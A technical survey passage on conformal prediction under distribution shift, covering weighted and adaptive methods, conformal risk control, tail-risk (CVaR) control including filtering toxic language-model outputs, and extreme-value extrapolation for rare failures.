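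Some such condition is unavoidable. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, proved that if the inputs are continuous and a test keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% for every pair of distributions with the same relation between inputs and outputs, then it detects any given change at most 5% of the time. That is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time. The result doesn't apply to the Hu–Lei test, because that test's guarantee is asymptotic and covers only distributions for which the weights can be estimated well. So "distribution-free" in the original title is an overstatement when the mix of inputs has changed.

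If the test finds no change, it may have had too little data, and Hu and Lei say only that methods based on covariate shift "may be plausible" after such a result. The test also requires labelled new cases, which limits its use in calibration. A user with 200 of them could calibrate on those directly and get coverage with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The test is more useful when new labels are scarce and the old data set is large, or when the user also wants to retrain the model on the old data.

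### A bound for changes of unknown form

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, allow any kind of change, including one in the relation between input and answer. The user fixes a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for each calibration case before seeing the data, usually giving recent cases more weight, and computes a weighted quantile as before, with a weight of 1 for the new case. For independent cases, they prove that

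loss of coverage ≤ 2 × (w_1 d_1 + … + w_n d_n) / (1 + w_1 + … + w_n),

where d_i is the total variation distance between the distribution of case i and that of the new case. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration cases, and the distance grows by 0.0001 with each step back in time. With equal weights, the bound on the loss of coverage is 10 percentage points. If each case instead gets 0.99 times the weight of the one after it, the bound falls to 2 points, but the effective sample size falls to about 200 cases. Setting every weight to zero would remove the loss, but the interval would be the whole number line.

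On Australian electricity-use data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version's coverage stayed close to it. Fixed weights don't reduce coverage if the data turn out to be exchangeable, but weights estimated for covariate shift have no such guarantee.

However, the bound can be very loose. When hard cases rise from 20% to 50%, the distance is 0.3, and with equal weights the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 60 percentage points, although the actual loss is 7.5. Barber and colleagues also give a tighter version that compares only the model's errors, so changes in features the model ignores don't count. The distances are unknown in both versions, so the bound can help users choose weights but can't certify a deployed system's coverage. Users also can't tell in advance whether coverage will be too low or too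 high.

### Adjusting the error rate as answers arrive

If the true answer arrives after each prediction, the user can correct the sets by watching how often they miss. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a working level α(t) that changes at every step:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where err(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which widens the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore balances nine hits.

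The proof makes no assumption about the data. If the working level falls below 0, the rule returns every possible answer, so it can't miss and the level rises again. If the level goes above 1, the rule returns an empty set, which must miss, and the level falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates shows that the total excess of misses over the target, multiplied by γ, equals the distance that the level has moved. Since that distance is limited, the observed miss rate after T steps differs from α by at most

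(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (Tγ).

With a starting level of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, the bound is 0.905/50, or about 1.8 percentage points. For daily stock market predictions, 10,000 steps take about 40 years. After 1,000 steps the bound is 18 points, too wide to be very useful. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the sets' width fluctuate more.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, using only the previous 1,250 trading days for each prediction. They plotted four stocks for which a fixed α clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, average coverage over 500-day windows stayed about as close to 90% as it would have if misses were independent and random. The method did well on the other eight stocks too. They also replicated the core of the *Washington Post*'s election-night model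 on about 3,000 counties, ordered from east to west to imitate the order of reporting. Coverage with a fixed α dropped sharply whenever the count reached a new time zone, while adaptive coverage stayed near 90%.

The choice of score still mattered with the adaptive rule. When Gibbs and Candès stopped dividing the prediction errors for stocks by the predicted volatility, coverage swung much further from the target.

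### What a long-run average permits

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes coverage averaged over a stream as a weaker guarantee than the usual one. It does not guarantee coverage at any particular step. Like the marginal guarantee, it allows a useless mix of unbounded and empty sets, and the adaptive rule can come close to producing one. Suppose errors suddenly become larger than any in the calibration set, and nobody updates that set. Starting from a level of 0.1, the rule's sets miss the answer 23 times in a row before the level falls below zero. The rule then settles into a cycle of roughly nine unbounded sets and one miss, which gives the correct long-run rate even though no bounded set ever contains the answer.

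Gibbs and Candès prove a result about individual steps, under a model in which the environment moves randomly between states and the process has reached a steady state. Even in the ideal case, with the best working level drifting by an average of only 0.0001 per step, the result guarantees only that the typical deviation from 90% coverage is at most about 12 percentage points.

A guarantee on the average miss rate also allows all the misses to fall on one group. The rule requires finding out after each prediction whether the set missed. A weather service has that information the next day, but a hospital predicting five-year survival waits five years. Gibbs and Candès left outcomes that arrive late or in large batches as open problems. If outcomes arrive only for some cases, the guarantee covers only those cases.

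### How many new answers are needed

Without new answers, the user needs an assumption that links the old data to the new. One is covariate shift, and another is label shift, in which the mix of classes changes but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. Class-wise thresholds of the kind Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman used keep their coverage under label shift. If a disease becomes five times as common but the inputs from ill patients have the same distribution as before, the sets still include "ill" for the promised share of those patients.

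Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that some such link is necessary. Suppose a clinic starts to receive an unfamiliar kind of scan. These patients may all be healthy, or some may be ill and the model gives them a low probability of illness. No amount of old labelled data and new unlabelled scans can distinguish the two cases. A method that guarantees coverage of ill patients in both cases must therefore include "ill" in the prediction sets for many of the unfamiliar scans, which makes those sets unnecessarily large if the patients are all healthy.

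Han and colleagues calculate how many new labels are needed to guarantee coverage after the data change. Their audit uses labelled new cases to set a separate threshold for each class, so that with high confidence all classes have the required coverage simultaneously. For 90% coverage and 95% confidence, a finite threshold requires at least 57 labelled cases per class with 10 classes, and 79 per class with 100 classes, or 7,900 in total. If a class has fewer, the audit includes it in every prediction set. Getting close to the best possible thresholds takes more data, and halving the tolerated error requires four times as many labels. Han and colleagues prove that no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

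*Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* addresses classification when the relation between input and answer drifts in a structured way. Its method combines labelled cases from the old and new populations and guarantees coverage in the new one. In experiments on action recognition and images, Han and colleagues found that class-wise thresholds from the old data helped under some shifts and failed under others.

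## From how often errors occur to how much they cost (2021 onward)

A coverage guarantee treats all misses equally, however harmful they are. If a classifier reads brain scans and gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses, leaving "stroke" out of a stroke patient's set counts the same as leaving "normal" out of a healthy patient's set. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example and sets the harm, or loss, of the first mistake at 100 and of the second at 0.1. Its method controls the risk, which is the average loss, instead of the share of misses. With these losses, leaving out "stroke" when it has a 1% chance adds 1 to the expected loss, while leaving out "normal" when it has a 90% chance adds only 0.09.

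Lihua Lei of Stanford University, who co-wrote that paper and two of the later papers discussed below, is a different person from Jing Lei. Jing Lei's publication list at Carnegie Mellon University, which runs to 2025, has no paper on risk control. However, one form of risk control builds partly on Jing Lei's work. It generalizes split conformal prediction and extends the upper bound on coverage that Jing Lei and colleagues proved.

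### Two guarantees about the average loss

Both guarantees apply to a family of prediction sets with one adjustable setting, λ. Raising λ enlarges the sets and never raises the loss. For a model that marks tumours in medical images, the set could contain every pixel with a tumour probability of at least 1 − λ, and the loss could be the share of the tumour's pixels that the set leaves out. The user wants the smallest λ that keeps the risk at or below a chosen level α. Here α limits the average loss instead of the miss rate.

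Bates and colleagues guarantee that the risk is at most α for all but a fraction δ of the calibration sets the user might have drawn. They compute an upper confidence bound on the risk at each λ and choose the smallest λ beyond which the bound stays below α. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the simplest bound adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the average calibration loss. With δ = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration cases, the added term is 0.034, so a target of 0.1 requires an average calibration loss below 0.066. Bates and colleagues recommend tighter bounds that account for how much the losses vary.

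Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, do without δ. They guarantee that the expected loss is at most α when averaged over calibration sets as well as new cases, as in ordinary conformal prediction. If B is the largest possible loss and L_i(λ) is the loss on calibration case i, their rule picks the smallest λ for which

(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The rule treats the new case as if it had the worst possible loss. With 99 cases, losses between 0 and 1, and α = 0.1, the calibration losses can add up to at most 9, because (9 + 1)/100 = 0.1. This limits their average to 9/99, or about 0.0909. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule allows nine misses among the 99 cases, which gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction. The simple bound above, with δ = 0.1, would add 0.108 to the average loss for 99 cases, so no λ could meet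 the target even if every calibration loss were zero.

The proof resembles the rank argument for coverage. If the user could see all n + 1 losses, they could choose the smallest λ that keeps the average loss at or below α. The new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that λ is at most α. The actual rule uses the largest possible loss for the new case, so the λ it gives is at least as large. A larger λ can't raise the loss, so the bound still holds.

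Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on four tasks, with 1,000 random splits of the data for each.

| Task and loss | Calibration cases | Target | Average loss | Standard deviation across splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour images: share of tumour pixels missed | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 |
| Photographs: share of objects missed | 4,000 | 0.1 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 |
| Photographs: distance from the true class in a hierarchy | 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0011 |
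| Questions: mismatch with the words of a correct answer | 2,500 | 0.3 | 0.2996 | 0.0150 |

The averages are just below their targets, as the theory predicts. But if the tumour results follow a bell curve, about 45% of the splits had an average loss above 0.1. Some of this variation comes from the test sets, which had only 781 images. A hospital that calibrates once and wants to limit the chance that its average loss will exceed the target needs the guarantee of Bates and colleagues, and has to accept larger prediction sets.

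### When a larger set can do more harm

The last step of the proof fails if enlarging the set can raise the loss. For example, the share of marked pixels that are healthy tissue can go up or down as the set grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that with such losses, their rule's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum.

This is because a rule that tries many settings may find a bad one that did well by luck. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, give a formula for a simple case in which each setting but the last has a 20% chance of a loss of 1 on any case, independently of the other settings, and the last is always safe. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 0.1, each bad setting has about a 0.27% chance of passing. If there are 100 bad settings, the rule usually rejects them all, and the expected loss is about 0.05. If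 there are 1,000, at least one usually passes, and the expected loss is about 0.19. This can't happen when losses can only fall as λ rises, because the settings no longer provide independent chances of a lucky result.

One remedy is to assign each setting of λ the largest loss that it or any larger setting would incur. This restores the guarantee, but the resulting sets are too large to be useful unless the loss nearly always falls as λ grows. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) drops the condition on the loss and instead requires the algorithm that chooses λ to be stable, a requirement similar to the one in Jing Lei's analysis of cross-conformal prediction. If leaving a case out of the calibration data raises the expected loss on that case by at most β, then aiming for α − β keeps the risk at or below α. For losses that only fall, β is zero and the result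 is the original guarantee.

Angelopoulos applied this to an image classifier that abstains when its confidence is low, with a target of 90% accuracy on the images it does classify. With 1,000 calibration cases, the estimated β was 0.006, and the correction raised accuracy from slightly below 90% to slightly above it. For the share of healthy tissue among marked pixels, the estimated β with 500 calibration cases was about 0.00007, which is too small to matter. In practice, the finite-sample guarantee depends on these estimates, which come from resampling the calibration data, and Angelopoulos leaves open whether such estimates come with a guarantee.

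Aldirawi and colleagues avoid estimating β by limiting the number of settings available to the rule. With 100 settings and losses between 0 and 1, they prove that the expected loss exceeds the target by at most 0.056 for 1,000 calibration cases and 0.018 for 10,000. A user with 1,000 cases who needs a risk of at most 0.1 would therefore set the target at 0.044. The last setting must also meet this stricter target on average. Halving the correction takes four times as many cases, though it barely changes if the number of settings doubles.

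### The average and the tail

A limit on the average loss does not show how bad the worst cases are. A system that always loses 0.1 has the same risk, or average loss, as one that loses 1 in a tenth of cases and nothing in the rest. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) distinguishes them by averaging the loss over only a given fraction of cases, those with the highest losses. Over the worst tenth, CVaR is 0.1 for the first system and 1 for the second.

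Banks have also long used value at risk, a quantile of the loss, such as the level that 90% of cases do not exceed. In this example, the 90% quantile is 0.1 for the first system and 0 for the second, so the system with the disasters looks safer. Conformal risk control can limit a quantile if the user counts a loss of 1 whenever the original loss exceeds the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether a similar method could control CVaR on average.

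In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) control CVaR with high probability by bounding the whole distribution of losses. They sort the calibration losses and compute, for each one, a lower limit on the share of future losses that will not exceed it. All these limits hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. They assume that any loss above the largest calibration loss is the worst possible. This gives a pessimistic loss distribution whose CVaR is an upper bound on the true CVaR. It also bounds the mean and any quantile, so the user can change the measure later without recalibrating.

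Bounds on the tail are looser than bounds on the mean because few observations fall in the tail. If all of 100 calibration losses are zero, then at 95% confidence up to 3% of future losses could still be above zero, and each of those could be as high as 1. The mean loss is then at most 0.03, but CVaR over the worst tenth could be as high as 0.3. Snell and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested their method on labelling objects in photographs. The tightest guarantee for the mean was 0.055, close to the actual 0.048. For CVaR it was 0.419, about twice the actual 0.207, and two of the five methods gave guarantees of 0.97 or more, which are almost useless for losses that can't exceed 1.

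Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, partly answered the open question about CVaR. They use a formula in which CVaR over the worst tenth is the smallest value, over all choices of t, of

t + 10 × (the average amount by which the loss exceeds t).

For any fixed t, this is the average of a modified loss that still falls as the set grows, so the ordinary rule can control it. The true CVaR can't exceed this average. The user must choose t without looking at the calibration data. The factor of ten also raises the minimum number of calibration cases, from 9 to 99 for losses up to 1 and a target of 0.1.

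### Limiting toxic answers from a language model

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) apply tail control to toxic text in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*. They treat human ratings as the true measure of harm, but nobody can collect a human rating for every answer while a model is in use. An automatic toxicity score can be computed for every answer but may disagree with the human raters. They therefore use human ratings to choose a cutoff for the automatic score.

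1. Generate several answers to each calibration prompt and have people rate them all.
2. For each possible cutoff, keep the answers with an automatic score below it. The prompt's loss is the worst human rating among those answers.
3. Choose the highest cutoff for which an upper confidence bound on CVaR is at most α, and remains so at every lower cutoff.
4. In use, generate answers to a new prompt until one scores below the cutoff, and return that answer.

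A stricter cutoff can only remove answers, so it never increases the loss. The method does not retrain the language model, and the guarantee requires no assumptions about the model or the quality of the automatic score. If the score is poor, the method needs a stricter cutoff and more attempts per answer.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 prompts, with 40 answers to each from Llama 2 7B, a language model Meta released in 2023. Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier, stood in for human raters, and copies of it retrained on skewed data provided the automatic scores. The rank correlations between these scores and the stand-in ratings were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78. The researchers used 60% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing, with targets from 0.15 to 0.35 for CVaR over the worst half, quarter and tenth of prompts. Average CVaR on the test prompts stayed within the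 target for all three versions of the method, and the number of attempts fell as the automatic score agreed better with the ratings. The experiment tests the statistics but not how well the method works with human judgement.

The version that needed the fewest attempts estimates CVaR from the sample and adds a margin based on a normal approximation. Chen and colleagues say their framework gives finite-sample guarantees, but their theorem for this version holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit. The other two versions use bounds like those of Snell and colleagues, which hold at the actual sample size but are more conservative.

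In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested the approximate version on three image and text tasks with only 200 calibration cases. CVaR over the worst fifth of 500 test cases stayed within its target in about 84% of runs, compared with the required 90%. This comparison is somewhat unfair because Chen and colleagues' guarantee concerns the whole population, and a sample of 500 adds random variation. Under a normal approximation, a method that met the population guarantee exactly would pass this test in about 86% of runs, so most of the shortfall may come from sampling variation.

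Shi and colleagues' own method accounts for that variation. The sorted calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 intervals, and if there are no ties, every way of distributing the test losses among these intervals is equally likely. The method simulates many such distributions, gives each test loss the highest value in its interval, and calculates the CVaR each time. The upper bound is the 90th percentile of these simulated CVaRs. In the same experiments, this method met the target in 92% to 96% of runs. On object labelling, its prediction sets contained 3.3 labels on average, compared with 6.8 for the best of Snell and colleagues' methods.

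All of these guarantees require new prompts to resemble the calibration prompts, and users who try to provoke toxic answers would change the mix of prompts. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) gives a method that adjusts as losses arrive. It controls the CVaR of the observed losses even if an adversary picks the data, but only in the long run.

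### How many cases a rare failure takes

For flood defences and bank reserves, a miss rate of one in ten is far too high. A bounded interval with a guaranteed miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration cases. With exactly that many, the margin is the largest error among them. Because this guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, about 37% of sets of that size would give a true miss rate above one in a million. To be 95% confident that a particular set gives a miss rate no higher than that, the user needs about three million cases.

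The limit remains when the method controls average loss instead of the miss rate. Conformal risk control needs at least B/α − 1 calibration cases to return anything smaller than the largest set, where B is the worst possible loss and α is the target average. In the stroke example, where the worst loss is 100, a target of 0.1 requires 999 cases. If the worst possible loss is a million times the target, the minimum is again 999,999. The method gives no guarantee if the loss has no upper bound.

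In *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) get bounded intervals from fewer cases by extrapolating. They fit a standard curve for extreme values, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the largest calibration errors and use it to estimate errors larger than any in the data. To be cautious, they use the upper end of a confidence interval for that estimate. For one-day-ahead forecasts of river flow, their method improved on the standard one, whose intervals were either too narrow or uninformative.

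The extrapolation depends heavily on the curve's shape parameter, which measures how heavy the tail is. Suppose the user fits the curve to the largest tenth of the errors and wants the level that only one error in a million exceeds. With a shape parameter of 0.1, this level is above the start of the tail by about 22 times the curve's scale parameter. With 0.3, it is above by about 102 times the scale parameter. With a small calibration set, the user may be unable to distinguish between these two shape parameters. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) therefore describes the method's coverage as asymptotic and dependent on certain assumptions.

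The calibration cases must also include the kinds of events that the system will face. *Reaching the Tail* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the calibration set at 254 cases and varied how many came from months with rare events. Coverage for current-month forecasts rose from 81.5% with no such months to 89.2% with 16. Coverage rose from 62.7% to 67.8% for forecasts six months ahead and did not change for forecasts one and three months ahead.

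For very rare failures, the need for many cases conflicts with the need for relevant ones. At one forecast a day, a river gauge would take more than 2,700 years to produce 999,999 calibration cases. The climate and the river would change over that time, so the oldest cases would no longer be exchangeable with tomorrow's.
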